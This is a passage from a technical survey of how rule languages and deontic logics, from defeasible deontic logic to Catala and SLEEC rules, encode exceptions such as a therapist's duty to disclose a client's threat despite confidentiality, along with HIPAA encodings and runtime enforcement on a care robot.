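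Weights can handle small and unlikely harms, but they bring back a problem that Dargasz raises about training agents with numerical rewards. The numbers implicitly determine how the agent resolves moral conflicts, and people lose direct control over the outcome. Here, two numbers that someone chose for another purpose imply that a therapist should keep quiet about a 40 percent chance of serious harm, though nobody decided that.

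## Deriving obligations and permissions in defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic takes facts, rules and a list of which rules override which, and uses a fixed procedure without weights to work out what is obligatory and what is permitted. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri et al., 2012) extended it to explicit permissions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in a logic of this family.

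### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory is a triple (F, R, >). F contains the facts of the case and R contains the rules. The superiority relation > lists priorities, so r > t means that r beats t when both apply and their conclusions conflict. There are three kinds of rule:

- **Obligation rules**, such as Conf ⇒ₒ ¬Disclose, support an obligation.
- **Permission rules**, such as Threat ⇒ₚ Disclose, support a strong permission.
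- **Defeaters**, such as Threat ⇝ Disclose, block an obligation to do the opposite but support no conclusion of their own.

The running example becomes:

- c: Conf ⇒ₒ ¬Disclose
- s: Threat ⇒ₚ Disclose
- s > c

A rule applies if all its conditions hold. A condition such as O¬Disclose holds only once that obligation has been proved from the theory, while a plain condition such as *Threat* must be among the facts. For an ordinary client, *Threat* is not among the facts, so a rule that requires it does not apply. The duty of silence therefore follows, and the program never derives that the client is harmless.

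### The proof conditions

The notation ~q stands for the opposite of q, so ~Disclose is ¬Disclose and ~¬Disclose is Disclose. The tag +∂ₒ q means the theory proves q as an obligation, and −∂ₒ q means it refutes q as an obligation by showing that no such proof exists. The tags +∂ₚ q and −∂ₚ q have the corresponding meanings for strong permission.

A theory proves that q is obligatory if an obligation rule for q applies and every rule for ~q either fails or loses to a stronger rule for q. Any kind of rule can beat an opposing obligation rule, but only an obligation rule can beat a permission rule or a defeater. In symbols, with R[q] for the rules that have q as their conclusion, +∂ₒ q holds if:

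1. some r ∈ Rₒ[q] applies, and
2. for every u ∈ R[~q], either u fails or some t > u applies, where t ∈ R[q] if u is an obligation rule and t ∈ Rₒ[q] if it is not.

For a permission, only opposing obligation rules matter. +∂ₚ q holds if:

1. some r ∈ Rₚ[q] applies, and
2. for every u ∈ Rₒ[~q], either u fails or some t ∈ R[q] with t > u applies.

If the list of facts already includes an obligation or a permission, the theory proves it immediately, and it blocks contrary conclusions.

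Permission rules never attack each other, so a theory can prove both that the therapist may disclose and that she may keep quiet. Weak permission needs no separate rules, because q is weakly permitted exactly when −∂ₒ ~q holds.

An obligation to do something implies a weak permission to do it, but not a strong one, because only a permission rule can prove a strong permission. In the input/output systems of Olszewski and colleagues, by contrast, obligation implies strong permission if the norms are coherent. In defeasible deontic logic, an Illinois lawyer who must reveal a client's threat has no strong permission to reveal it, so a rule with P Disclose among its conditions would not apply to her.

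### Running the example

Suppose the only fact is *Conf*.

1. Rule c is an obligation rule for ¬Disclose, and its condition is a fact, so it applies.
2. The only rule for Disclose is s, which fails because *Threat* is not a fact.
3. Nothing opposes c, so +∂ₒ ¬Disclose.
4. The only permission rule for Disclose has failed, so −∂ₚ Disclose.

The therapist must keep quiet, and disclosure is neither weakly nor strongly permitted. Now add *Threat* to the facts.

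1. Rule c still applies.
2. Rule s now applies too. The duty of silence survives only if an obligation rule for ¬Disclose beats s. The only candidate is c, which ranks below s, so −∂ₒ ¬Disclose. Disclosure is weakly permitted.
3. Rule s is a permission rule for Disclose, and it beats c, the only obligation rule on the other side. So +∂ₚ Disclose, and disclosure is strongly permitted as well.
4. No rule obliges her to disclose, so −∂ₒ Disclose. Silence is weakly permitted.

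The priority s > c matters only in step 3. If the encoder omits it, c still can't defeat s, so the theory still doesn't prove the duty of silence. But s can't defeat c either, so the theory no longer proves the strong permission. An explicit permission without a ranking is therefore enough to block a prohibition, but not to prove that the act is strongly permitted.

### Three ways to write the exception

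The safety exception could also be a defeater or an opposing obligation. The table shows the results when both *Conf* and *Threat* are facts.

| Exception written as | Ranked above confidentiality | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule: Threat ⇒ₚ Disclose | Disclosure strongly permitted, silence weakly permitted | Both only weakly permitted |
| Defeater: Threat ⇝ Disclose | Both only weakly permitted | Both only weakly permitted |
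| Obligation rule: Threat ⇒ₒ Disclose | Disclosure obligatory | Both only weakly permitted |

As the right-hand column shows, a program without priorities gives the same answer whether the profession wrote that the therapist may disclose, that her duty doesn't apply, or that she must disclose. An encoder who tested only unranked rules would therefore not notice if they had chosen the wrong kind of rule.

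An opposing obligation is a poor way to express a permission, even when the rules are ranked by priority. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign permits them. If the exception is written as an obligation rule that overrides the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to make a U-turn.

The choice between a defeater and a permission rule is less clear-cut. Governatori and colleagues think that a defeater can express a strong permission, since explicit permissions in law mostly make exceptions to prohibitions. They show that the logic can count defeaters as permission rules with no other change, in which case the second row of the table matches the first. One reason not to do this for professional codes is that they use both "the duty does not apply" and "the therapist may disclose", and a plain defeater lets an encoder write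 the first differently from the second.

Even a plain defeater blocks more than the confidentiality rule, though. It attacks the conclusion that the therapist must stay silent, so it blocks every rule for that conclusion that doesn't rank above it. Suppose a court has ordered the therapist not to discuss the client with anyone. If the order hasn't been ranked above the defeater, a threat cancels both the duty to obey the order and the duty of confidentiality. An encoder who wants to suspend only confidentiality has to rank every other ban on disclosure above the defeater.

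Several rules can together defeat a set of opposing rules even if none of them could defeat the whole set alone. Suppose the profession and a clinic both forbid disclosure, and each has an emergency exception that ranks above its own ban but not above the other's. If both exceptions apply, each defeats one ban, and disclosure is strongly permitted. This seems right, because both authorities allow disclosure in emergencies.

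Circular priorities, like those from the therapy assistant's two corrections, are more dangerous here than under Horty's definitions. If an encoder wrote the assistant's two rules as a duty to report and a duty not to report, each would take priority over the other, so the theory would prove both duties instead of neither. Governatori and colleagues' proof that no act is both obligatory and forbidden assumes no such circles. A program should therefore check for them before it derives any obligations.

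### When the threat is already over

Suppose the police have already made the woman safe. If *Averted* is simply added to the facts, nothing changes, because no rule mentions it. The therapist may still disclose. To restore her duty, the encoder needs an exception to the exception:

- a: Conf, Averted ⇒ₒ ¬Disclose
- a > s

With *Conf*, *Threat* and *Averted* as facts, the procedure runs as follows:

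1. Rules c and a both support silence, and both apply.
2. Rule s applies and supports disclosure. It is a permission rule, so only an obligation rule can beat it. Rule a is one, and a > s.
3. So +∂ₒ ¬Disclose, and the duty is back.
4. To prove the permission, s or another rule for disclosure would have to beat a. None does, so −∂ₚ Disclose.

If the encoder writes a as a permission to keep quiet, Averted ⇒ₚ ¬Disclose, it can't defeat s, whatever its rank. Disclosure stays strongly permitted and silence becomes strongly permitted too, so the therapist has a liberty, although the drafter meant to remove her permission to disclose. If a is a plain defeater, it has no effect.

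It is a little awkward that the encoder has to impose the duty of silence a second time, when all that has happened is that the reason for lifting it has gone. A later version of the logic, which Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, describe, avoids this because it also has constitutive rules, with arrows marked C. The encoder can then write:

- Threat ⇒C LiveThreat
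- Averted ⇝C ¬LiveThreat
- LiveThreat ⇒ₚ Disclose

Once the threat is over, the defeater blocks the proof of *LiveThreat*. The safety exception no longer applies because its condition can't be proved, so the original confidentiality rule automatically applies again. This is reinstatement in the same sense as for prima facie duties. It also separates whether there is still a danger from what the therapist may do about it.

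### Duties and permissions in order

The conclusion of a rule can be a sequence. The connective ⊗ builds sequences of obligations, in which each new obligation arises only if someone violates the one before. The confidentiality rule could be:

Conf ⇒ₒ ¬Disclose ⊗ Apologise

A therapist who gossips violates her duty of confidentiality, so she must apologise. When she warns a woman about a threat, s removes that duty, so she violates nothing and no obligation to apologise follows. The simpler rule Conf ∧ Disclose ⇒ O Apologise required an apology in both cases.

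The 2012 definitions treat an obligation as violated unless the facts record that the person fulfilled it. If a therapist asks the program in advance whether she may disclose, neither *Disclose* nor ¬*Disclose* is a fact yet, so the program wrongly derives an obligation to apologise. The 2023 version treats an obligation as violated only if there is evidence that the person did the opposite of what it required.

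Governatori and colleagues' own addition is ⊙, which puts permissions in order of preference. A profession that prefers therapists to call the police could write:

Threat ⇒ₚ TellPolice ⊙ WarnVictim

This also requires the encoder to split the confidentiality rule into separate bans on telling the police and warning the victim, and to rank the exception above both. After a threat, the theory proves that the therapist may tell the police. The derivation stops there, so the ban on warning the victim remains in force. If a court order that outranks the exception forbids her to contact the police, the theory refutes the first permission and the second is derived, so she may warn the victim.

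This is different from letting her choose. Governatori and colleagues apply ⊙ to a provision of American copyright law that lets an owner elect statutory damages instead of actual damages, and they read "instead" as making actual damages the default. But under their definitions, the second permission can be derived only when the theory refutes the first, whereas the statute lets the owner pick the second while the first is still available. Two separate permission rules would fit the statute better.

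The fallback also doesn't help when the obstacle is practical. If the police don't answer the phone, the therapist is still permitted to tell them, so the theory doesn't derive the permission to warn the victim. To cover this case, a drafter needs another rule, such as Threat, PoliceUnreachable ⇒ₚ WarnVictim.

### Why the computation is fast

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute every conclusion of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size, which they define as the number of rules plus the number of literal occurrences in them. Among the logics discussed earlier, checking formulas with explicit permissions is PSPACE-complete, and van der Torre and Tan's definition of validity involves every ordering of the rules.

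The algorithm shrinks the theory by deleting conditions that hold and rules whose conditions fail. When a rule has no conditions left, it applies, and the algorithm checks whether the opposing rules are weaker. Each conclusion allows further deletions, and the algorithm stops when a pass changes nothing. It can delete each occurrence of a literal only once, so the total number of deletions can't exceed the number of occurrences. The deletions therefore don't take quadratic time, even though the algorithm goes through the rules once for every literal.

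The complexity bound depends on the program finding, in constant time, the rules that mention a given literal. Governatori and colleagues do this with hash tables. The definition of size leaves out the priorities between rules. A thousand rules can have up to 499,500 priorities without forming a cycle, and the program has to read them all, so the bound seems to hold only if the list of priorities is short or counts towards the size.

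The logic also has no variables, so a rule about "any client" is shorthand for a separate copy of the rule for each client. If a therapist has thirty clients, that rule becomes thirty copies, and a rule about one client threatening another becomes 870, one for each ordered pair of clients.

The logic's other drawback is that it limits what a rule can express. Conditions and conclusions are built from single literals, so no rule can directly state the *Tarasoff* duty to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other reasonable step. Writing it as Warn ⊗ Police ⊗ Other would make warning the primary duty and the other steps remedies for not warning.

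The program also detects a conflict only between a literal and its exact opposite. If the confidentiality rule forbids *Disclose* and the exception permits *TellPolice*, it concludes that the therapist must not disclose and may tell the police, and it reports no conflict. Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, discuss a similar case, with a ban on camping and a permission to camp on Tuesdays. They suggest a defeasible rule under which a duty extends to whatever it implies unless another norm blocks this. The duty not to disclose would then normally include a duty not to tell the police, and the exception would remove that implied duty. Without such a rule, the encoder has to use the same atoms in the confidentiality rule and its exception.

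SPINdle, a theorem prover described in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, automates the computation for theories that fit these limits. It takes a theory in defeasible deontic logic and returns the theory's literals, each tagged by whether the theory proves it.

### Permissions that come from a conflict

When the code contains both a duty to keep quiet and a duty to disclose, and nothing ranks them, the logic makes both acts weakly permitted. That may seem harmless, but other rules can depend on it. Suppose the code also requires a therapist who is permitted to keep quiet about a threat to record her reasons. An encoder could write this in two ways:

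- P¬Disclose ⇒ₒ Record
- ¬O Disclose ⇒ₒ Record

In Governatori and colleagues' system, the first rule applies only if the theory proves a strong permission, so the conflict doesn't oblige her to record anything. The second rule applies because the theory refutes the duty to disclose. They also describe a variant in which a weak permission is enough for the first rule to apply.

Legal rules can depend on which kind of permission someone has. Governatori and Mullins imagine a tax code in which residents of Italy pay tax there on their worldwide income, but a treaty exempts some of them. Anyone exempt for another reason must declare where they pay. The treaty gives a strong permission not to pay, so the duty to declare applies only to people whose permission is weak.

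Governatori and Mullins consider three answers to an unresolved conflict between two duties: both acts are permitted, neither is, or the law has a gap. They reject the second because it would make whatever the person does illegal, although legal systems are supposed to be consistent and have principles for resolving conflicts. They reject the third because a judge has to decide whether a further rule that depends on the permission applies, which leaves the first. Their argument against a gap seems weaker than their argument against the second answer, because the judge could decide that nobody has established the permission and that the further rule therefore doesn't apply.

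In 2019 the Italian government banned the Sea Watch 3, a charity's ship, from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy, although maritime law required ships to help vessels in distress nearby. According to *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024), maritime law also requires a ship that is permitted not to help to alert the authorities and keep clear. An Italian court held that maritime law prevailed over the ban. If neither norm had prevailed and the conflict had yielded a weak permission not to help, a ship that stayed in the area would have broken the law. Without that permission, it could have stayed.

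### Where standard semantics lose weak permission

Governatori then proved that several standard ways of interpreting rules can't produce weak permissions from such a conflict. In a logic program, where *not* means "cannot be proved", the therapist's two duties become:

- obl(disclose) ← not obl(¬disclose)
- obl(¬disclose) ← not obl(disclose)

A third rule makes an act weakly permitted if the program can't prove an obligation to do the opposite. Under the well-founded semantics, each statement is true, false or undefined. Each duty holds only if the other is false, and nothing makes either false, so both stay undefined. The weak permissions depend on these duties, so they stay undefined too. Rewording a further rule so that it applies when there is "no obligation to disclose" doesn't help, because that condition is also undefined.

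The stable semantics instead gives two alternative sets of conclusions. In one, the therapist must disclose, and only disclosure is weakly permitted. In the other, she must stay silent, and only silence is weakly permitted. A sceptical reasoner accepts only the conclusions that appear in both sets, so it accepts neither permission.

The same happens in formal argumentation under the grounded semantics, which accepts an argument only if arguments it has already accepted defend it against every attack. The arguments for the two duties attack each other, so it accepts neither. But each still attacks the weak permission to do the opposite, and since no accepted argument defends that permission, the semantics does not accept it either. An explicit but unranked safety exception and the duty of silence also cancel each other out, so disclosure is not even weakly permitted.

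Defeasible deontic logic refutes a duty if an opposing rule applies and nothing beats that rule, even if the rule's own conclusion is not proved. An act is weakly permitted only if the duty to refrain from it is refuted, so failing to prove the duty is not enough. If a code says that a therapist must keep quiet when the clinic requires it, and the clinic requires it when the code does, the search for a proof loops. The theory then neither proves nor refutes the duty, so disclosure is neither forbidden nor weakly permitted.

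Governatori concludes that approaches using the standard semantics can't properly model full deontic reasoning. The theorems hold, but this conclusion follows only if a conflict ought to produce weak permissions, a view he and Mullins defended in 2019. Someone who prefers a gap could count the same theorems in favour of those semantics.

Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, offer a semantics that does produce the permissions. It treats arguments for weak permissions separately and rejects an ordinary argument once the premises of an attacking argument have been accepted, even if the attacking argument later fails. In the therapist example, it first accepts the facts *Conf* and *Threat*. The arguments for the two duties then rule each other out, leaving no argument against either weak permission. Governatori and Rotolo prove that every theory has exactly one set of results,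 that the accepted arguments never attack each other, and that the new semantics accepts everything the grounded semantics does. They expect the new semantics to match defeasible deontic logic but have not proved this. Their theories contain only facts and rules, so the semantics can't yet represent the priority of the safety exception over confidentiality.

Even defenders of weak permission don't want it to follow from every conflict. In their 2023 paper, Governatori and Rotolo describe a trial with equally good evidence for and against the defendant's responsibility. The court can't establish that he was responsible, so the presumption of innocence makes him not guilty. A further rule compensates people who were wrongly accused, but Governatori and Rotolo think the doubt should keep him from being compensated, because nobody has shown that the accusation was wrong. Ambiguity blocking stops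 the effects of a conflict where it arises, while ambiguity propagation lets the doubt carry over to later conclusions. Their logic has both, and a drafter can label each condition of a rule with the standard it has to meet.

They also argue that a weak permission should not hold if someone's punishment depends on it, since criminal law resolves doubts in favour of the accused. *Judicial Permission* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) models weak permission in criminal trials as a dialogue game with different standards of proof. Suppose it is an offence to force a therapist to disclose something she is permitted to keep confidential, and a clinic manager forces her to report a threat while her two duties conflict. Her weak permission to stay silent might be enough to require a note in the file, but on this view it would not be enough to convict the manager.

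## Exceptions in rule languages and working systems

Most software that applies rules doesn't use defeasible deontic logic. If a clinic wanted its record system to apply the confidentiality rule and the safety exception, it would probably choose a more widely used language. The table compares six: 

- logic programs, which draw conclusions from facts and rules
- XACML, a standard for access control
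- ODRL, a standard for stating what people may do with digital content
- LegalRuleML, a standard format for exchanging legal rules
- Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law
- SLEEC rules, a notation for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that robots should follow

| Language | Separates "may" from "must"? | If nobody recorded whether there is a threat | Does the order of rules matter? |
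|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program | Only if the encoder defines both | Counts as no threat | Sometimes, in Prolog |
| XACML | No | No threat, or an error | Under some settings |
| ODRL | Yes | Depends on the software | No |
| LegalRuleML | Yes | Depends on the software | No |
| Catala | Only if the encoder defines both | The program can't run | No |
| SLEEC rules | It has "must" but no "may" | The language assumes this can't happen | Yes, among exceptions |

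### When the program can't find a threat

The shortest encoding is a logic program:

- forbidden(disclose) ← conf, not threat
- permitted(disclose) ← threat

The word "not" stands for negation as failure, which treats *threat* as false if the program can't prove it. The program therefore derives a prohibition from an ordinary client's file, but not from a file that records a threat. The words "forbidden" and "permitted" have no built-in meaning, so the program could derive both without reporting a contradiction. To express a duty to disclose, an encoder has to add a third word, such as "required", and specify how it relates to the other two.

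Negation as failure makes the choice of atoms important. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) encoded a rule that a care robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. Their atom is "dressed", so the exception applies whenever the program can't prove that the user is dressed. A robot with a broken camera would therefore leave the curtains closed even for a dressed user, unless it had recorded that the user was highly distressed. In their classical version of the rule, if that fact about dress were missing, the program could derive neither a duty to open the curtains nor a duty to keep them closed.

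The clinic could make the same choice by recording *safe* instead of *threat*:

- forbidden(disclose) ← conf, safe
- permitted(disclose) ← not safe

A client whom nobody has assessed now counts as dangerous, and the therapist may talk to the police about him. The two programs give the same result for every client with a complete file, so a tester who used only complete files would miss the difference.

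Troquard and colleagues use two systems, answer set programming and Prolog. The order of rules makes no difference in answer set programming, but Prolog searches from top to bottom and has a command that stops the search at the first success. Their post office example uses this command to let a blind customer go ahead of someone who has agreed to give way. If two blind customers are waiting, the program calls whichever one comes first in its list of ticket numbers, even if the other arrived earlier.

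### Adding exceptions without editing the rule

In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (2021), Dennis and Perea del Olmo used Prolog to run a defeasible logic that keeps exceptions separate from the rules. In their Covid-19 example, everyone ought to get vaccinated, but a higher-ranked rule removes this duty for anyone with a medical reason not to. They could add exemptions as guidance changed without editing the original rule.

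Their medical example worked less well. An 88-year-old woman with severe anaemia refuses an examination and treatment. Under the encoded rules, an anaemic patient is not in her right mind unless she has a living will, and a refusal by someone not in her right mind doesn't count. With no living will on file, the system disregards her refusal and recommends treating her.

The system also recommends, in no set order, that the doctor obtain her consent, examine her and consult her next of kin. The output doesn't show that consent comes first or that the examination depends on it. A therapist's program would have the same problem with the advice to tell the client before disclosing a threat, since it would list a duty to tell him and a duty to tell the police without showing which comes first.

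Dennis and Perea del Olmo rank their rules by hand. The description logic of Casini and colleagues computes the ranking from the rules by repeatedly calling a classical reasoner, without raising the problem's complexity class. But the ranking follows specificity, so the safety exception removes the duty of silence only if the drafter writes it as Conf ∧ Threat ⇒ P Disclose. If the drafter writes Threat ⇒ P Disclose, the system can satisfy both rules by applying the permission only to threats not made in confidence, and the therapist must still keep quiet when a client confides a threat.

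### Permit, deny and the rule for combining them

XACML evaluates requests, such as a request to send a client's notes to the police. Each rule that applies returns Permit or Deny, and a combining algorithm turns these answers into one decision. Suppose the confidentiality rule returns Deny when *Conf* holds and the safety exception returns Permit when *Threat* holds. For a confidential remark, the possible decisions are:

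| Combining algorithm | Threat recorded | Threat unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Deny | Deny |
| Permit overrides | Permit | Indeterminate |
| First applicable, confidentiality listed first | Deny | Deny |
| First applicable, exception listed first | Permit | Indeterminate |

The last column assumes that the encoder has marked *Threat* as a fact that must be present. Without that marking, the exception doesn't apply and every row gives Deny. In practice, a cautious system also refuses the request after an Indeterminate result, but it can then log that it refused because a fact was missing.

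A combining algorithm applies to a whole policy. Under "permit overrides", the safety exception takes priority over the confidentiality rule and every other ban in the policy, including one that represents a court order. The encoder can protect the court order by putting it in an outer policy that uses "deny overrides", but the priority then depends on how the policies are nested, which someone reading only the exception wouldn't see.

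XACML can't express a duty to disclose. It only responds to requests, so a therapist who never makes one gets no response. An "obligation" in XACML is a task for the software that enforces the decision, such as writing a log entry. The model rule's "may reveal" and the Illinois rule's "shall reveal" would both become Permit.

ODRL has separate permissions, prohibitions and duties. Whoever writes a policy can choose one of three strategies for conflicts between permissions and prohibitions: permissions win, prohibitions win, or any conflict voids the whole policy, which is the default. If someone encodes the therapist's two rules in one policy without choosing a strategy, a single confided threat can void the policy for all her clients. None of the three strategies covers a conflict between a duty to disclose and a prohibition on disclosing.

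### Languages for legal texts

LegalRuleML comes closest to the vocabulary of defeasible deontic logic. Its XML tags mark a rule's conclusion as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, mark the rule itself as strict, defeasible or a defeater, and record which rule overrides which. The priority s > c carries over directly. However, it is a format for storing and exchanging rules and doesn't specify a single reasoning procedure. Two programs could read the same rules and produce different results for a client whose file doesn't mention threats.

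Catala, which Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, has a fixed procedure for handling exceptions. A drafter gives a quantity a base definition and attaches labelled exceptions to it. The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses that exception's value, and if none applies, it uses the base definition. If two exceptions at the same level apply, it stops with an error.

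In the therapist's case, the quantity could be the status of disclosure, with "forbidden" as the base value and "optional" as the exception for threats. Suppose the drafter adds a second exception that makes disclosure "required" under a court order, and both exceptions apply to the same client. Catala reports a conflict instead of choosing one by its order in the text. That seems right, because the drafter never said which exception should take priority.

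Catala has no notion of permission, so "optional" is only a label the drafter made up. It also has no value for "unknown". Somebody has to enter whether there is a threat before the program can run, so the rules leave it to whoever fills in the form to presume that clients are harmless. This matters less for the taxes and benefits that Catala was built for, because claimants usually know the relevant facts, such as how many children they have.

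### Encodings of HIPAA

HIPAA became a standard test for these methods because it is long, important and full of exceptions. In 2006, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Helen Nissenbaum encoded parts of it in temporal logic. Their framework has positive norms, which allow a transmission of information if a condition is met, and negative norms, which forbid it unless a condition is met. A transmission is lawful if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm. For example, a positive norm lets patients see their own health information, but a negative norm prevents the release of psychotherapy notes until a psychiatrist approves.

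In this framework, an encoder can't make an exception to a negative norm by adding a positive one. If the confidentiality rule is a negative norm, it still blocks a disclosure that a positive norm for safety would allow in response to a threat. The exception has to be written into the negative norm. HIPAA mostly avoids this problem because it forbids every disclosure that it doesn't permit or require. Confidentiality is then the default and needs no norm of its own, and the safety exception is another positive norm.

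*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) applies the same default to instructions people give an artificial agent. When Karli says "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", the agent adds an exception for that disclosure and still assumes it may not share anything else about her health. Under the opposite default, where an agent may do anything nobody has forbidden, her sentence would change nothing unless she had already asked for secrecy.

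Peifung Lam, John Mitchell and Sharada Sundaram (2009) turned parts of HIPAA into a logic program for checking messages in a medical messaging system. A message may go out if some clause permits it and no clause forbids it. Henry DeYoung and colleagues (2010) encoded all the disclosure provisions of HIPAA and a financial privacy law. They attached each exception to the norms it qualifies and separated conditions a computer can check from those that depend on someone's beliefs or judgement.

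This separation led to a better way of handling missing facts. In 2011, Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Datta published an auditing method in which a condition can be true, false or unknown. Their program checks what it can against the logs and returns a shorter policy containing only the conditions that are still unknown. For a therapist who called the police, it might confirm that she made the call and that the recipient was able to prevent the harm, and leave an auditor to decide whether she believed in good faith that the threat was serious. A program using negation as failure would have treated that belief as false because the logs didn't establish it.

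In 2012, Omar Chowdhury and colleagues compared XACML, the more widely used access-control standard, with the features that HIPAA requires. They found that it still lacked several, so they designed extensions to its enforcement engine.

### What "unless" means in a SLEEC rule

The people who encoded HIPAA started with a legal text. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a way to write rules where no such text exists. A team of lawyers, ethicists and engineers starts with principles such as dignity, writes a default rule for each thing the agent can do, then looks for conflicts and adds exceptions. This method applies Richardson's idea of specifying norms to robots. One example rule requires a care robot to protect the user's sensitive personal information unless the user permits disclosure.

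Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, gave these rules a formal language. An event triggers a rule, the rule requires or forbids a response, and "unless" clauses test conditions that the agent can always look up. The therapist's rule might be:

when ClientConfides then not Disclose within 365 days unless threat

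An "unless" clause with no response of its own removes the duty without adding another. A clause with a response, such as "Unless threat then Disclose", would require disclosure. The language can therefore express "the duty does not apply" and "the therapist must disclose", but not "the therapist may disclose". An ethicist who wants to protect a permission from later bans, as Rex did for hunting on Saturdays, can't express that permission in the language.

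The language also struggles with long-lasting duties. Yaman and colleagues require a time limit on every ban because a ban without one would disable the event permanently, which is roughly what confidentiality is supposed to do. And the agent checks the "unless" conditions when the trigger occurs. If the client confides on Monday and makes a threat on Thursday, *threat* was false at the moment that counted, so the ban stays in force for the rest of the year. The drafter could use a request for information as the trigger instead:

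when InformationRequested then not Disclose within 1 hour unless threat

This rule takes account of Thursday's threat, but it no longer stops the therapist from gossiping when nobody has asked.

Two or more "unless" clauses create another ambiguity. Suppose the therapist must stay silent, unless there is a threat, in which case she tells the police, unless there is a court order, in which case she releases the file. A court order arrives for a client who has never threatened anyone. Yaman and colleagues apply the last clause whose condition holds, so she must release the file. Troquard and colleagues treat each clause as an exception to the one before it, so the court order clause applies only if there is also a threat, and she must stay silent.

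The disagreement comes from the meaning of "unless" in ordinary English. Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. Quine, who read "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ". On this reading, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she attends when she is in Rome, since she could still join remotely. The phrase "in which case" then introduces what happens if she is there. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces "unless" with "if … then … else" because chains of Quine's "unless" lead to inconsistencies. This replacement is probably a good idea for rules that more than one program will read.

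### Finding conflicts before the rules run

Yaman and colleagues also built a checker that looks for conflicts between pairs of rules. It translates each rule into a process, runs the two processes together in a model checker, and searches for a sequence of events after which nothing can happen except the passage of time. In one example, a firefighting drone must fly home within a minute when its battery is critical, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The checker found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, the drone gets stuck 47 seconds later.

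The therapist could have a similar pair of rules:

- when ThreatMade then WarnVictim within 60 minutes
- when PoliceCalled then not WarnVictim within 1 day

Each rule looks sensible on its own, since the police may not want anyone to alert the victim before they have a plan. But if the therapist calls the police first, she can't comply with both. She could avoid the conflict by warning the victim first, but the checker would still report it, because the rules also permit her to call the police first.

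Some faults involve more than two rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check a whole rule set at once by turning each possible fault into a question about whether some sequence of events exists. They rewrite "unless" as an ordinary negated condition and then look for:

- **Conflicts:** triggering a rule makes a violation inevitable, either always or in some situation.
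- **Redundancy:** no sequence of events breaks this rule while obeying all the others.
- **Restrictiveness:** the rules exclude something the system is supposed to do.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules allow something that worries the people who wrote them.

Redundancy has to be checked against the whole set of rules. Suppose the therapist must call her supervisor immediately after a threat, tell the police within 20 minutes of that call, and tell the police within 30 minutes of the threat. The first two rules together make the third redundant, though neither does so alone. If someone later extends the 20 minutes to 40, the third rule matters again. This is the distinction between weak and strong redundancy from the debate about permissive norms, and it gives teams a reason to keep a record of any rule they delete because a checker flagged it as redundant.

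Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine projects, including a care robot, a hospital triage system and a drone that looks for diseased trees. The rule sets had 233 rules and 62 problems. The rule writers were in a separate group from the tool's developers but were also co-authors of the paper, so it is less clear how well the tool would serve a hospital committee that had never seen it. The method misses some conflicts that depend on a chain of rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes pairwise and whole-set checking as complementary.

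A checker can find a conflict between confidentiality and safety, but the people who wrote the rules have to resolve it. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the notification in some situations, so preventing harm conflicts with the user's privacy and autonomy. The tool can show the rule writers exactly when this happens. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to explain a checker's output to people without technical training and suggest ways to resolve the problems it finds.

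### Enforcing the rules on a robot

Until recently, most work on SLEEC rules stopped once the rules were consistent. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, made a robot obey them while it works. Their scenario is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals. Separate software wraps around the robot and runs a loop:

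1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention.
2. An enforcer applies the rules to these conditions and works out the robot's obligations.
3. An executor turns the obligations into tasks, which take precedence over whatever the robot had planned.

Because the rules sit outside the robot's main program, the team can replace them while the robot is running.

One of the robot's nine rules concerns confidentiality. If someone asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares it unless the patient hasn't consented or the person lacks authorisation. In those cases, it refuses and explains why. Disclosure is therefore the general rule and confidentiality is the exception. If the robot has no record of whether the patient consented, its behaviour depends on which fact the programmer chose to store. When unknown facts count as false, the robot refuses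 if the stored fact is "consent given" but shares the data if it is "consent refused".

To test the system, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and simulated the robot's perception. The enforced obligation matched the expected one every time. The software added 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104, a delay that a patient would hardly notice. Applying the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average. More than half of the total was spent in the enforcer, probably on tasks such as updating its stored facts and setting up the call to the program that applies the rules. In a further 5,500 tests with artificial rule sets, the time for applying the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still only 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of the largest published one they considered.

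So speed isn't the obstacle. The harder question is whether the expected obligations were the right ones, and the tests couldn't answer it, because the expected answers came from the same reading of the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues adopt the nested reading of "unless" from Troquard and colleagues. One mealtime rule, slightly shortened, is:

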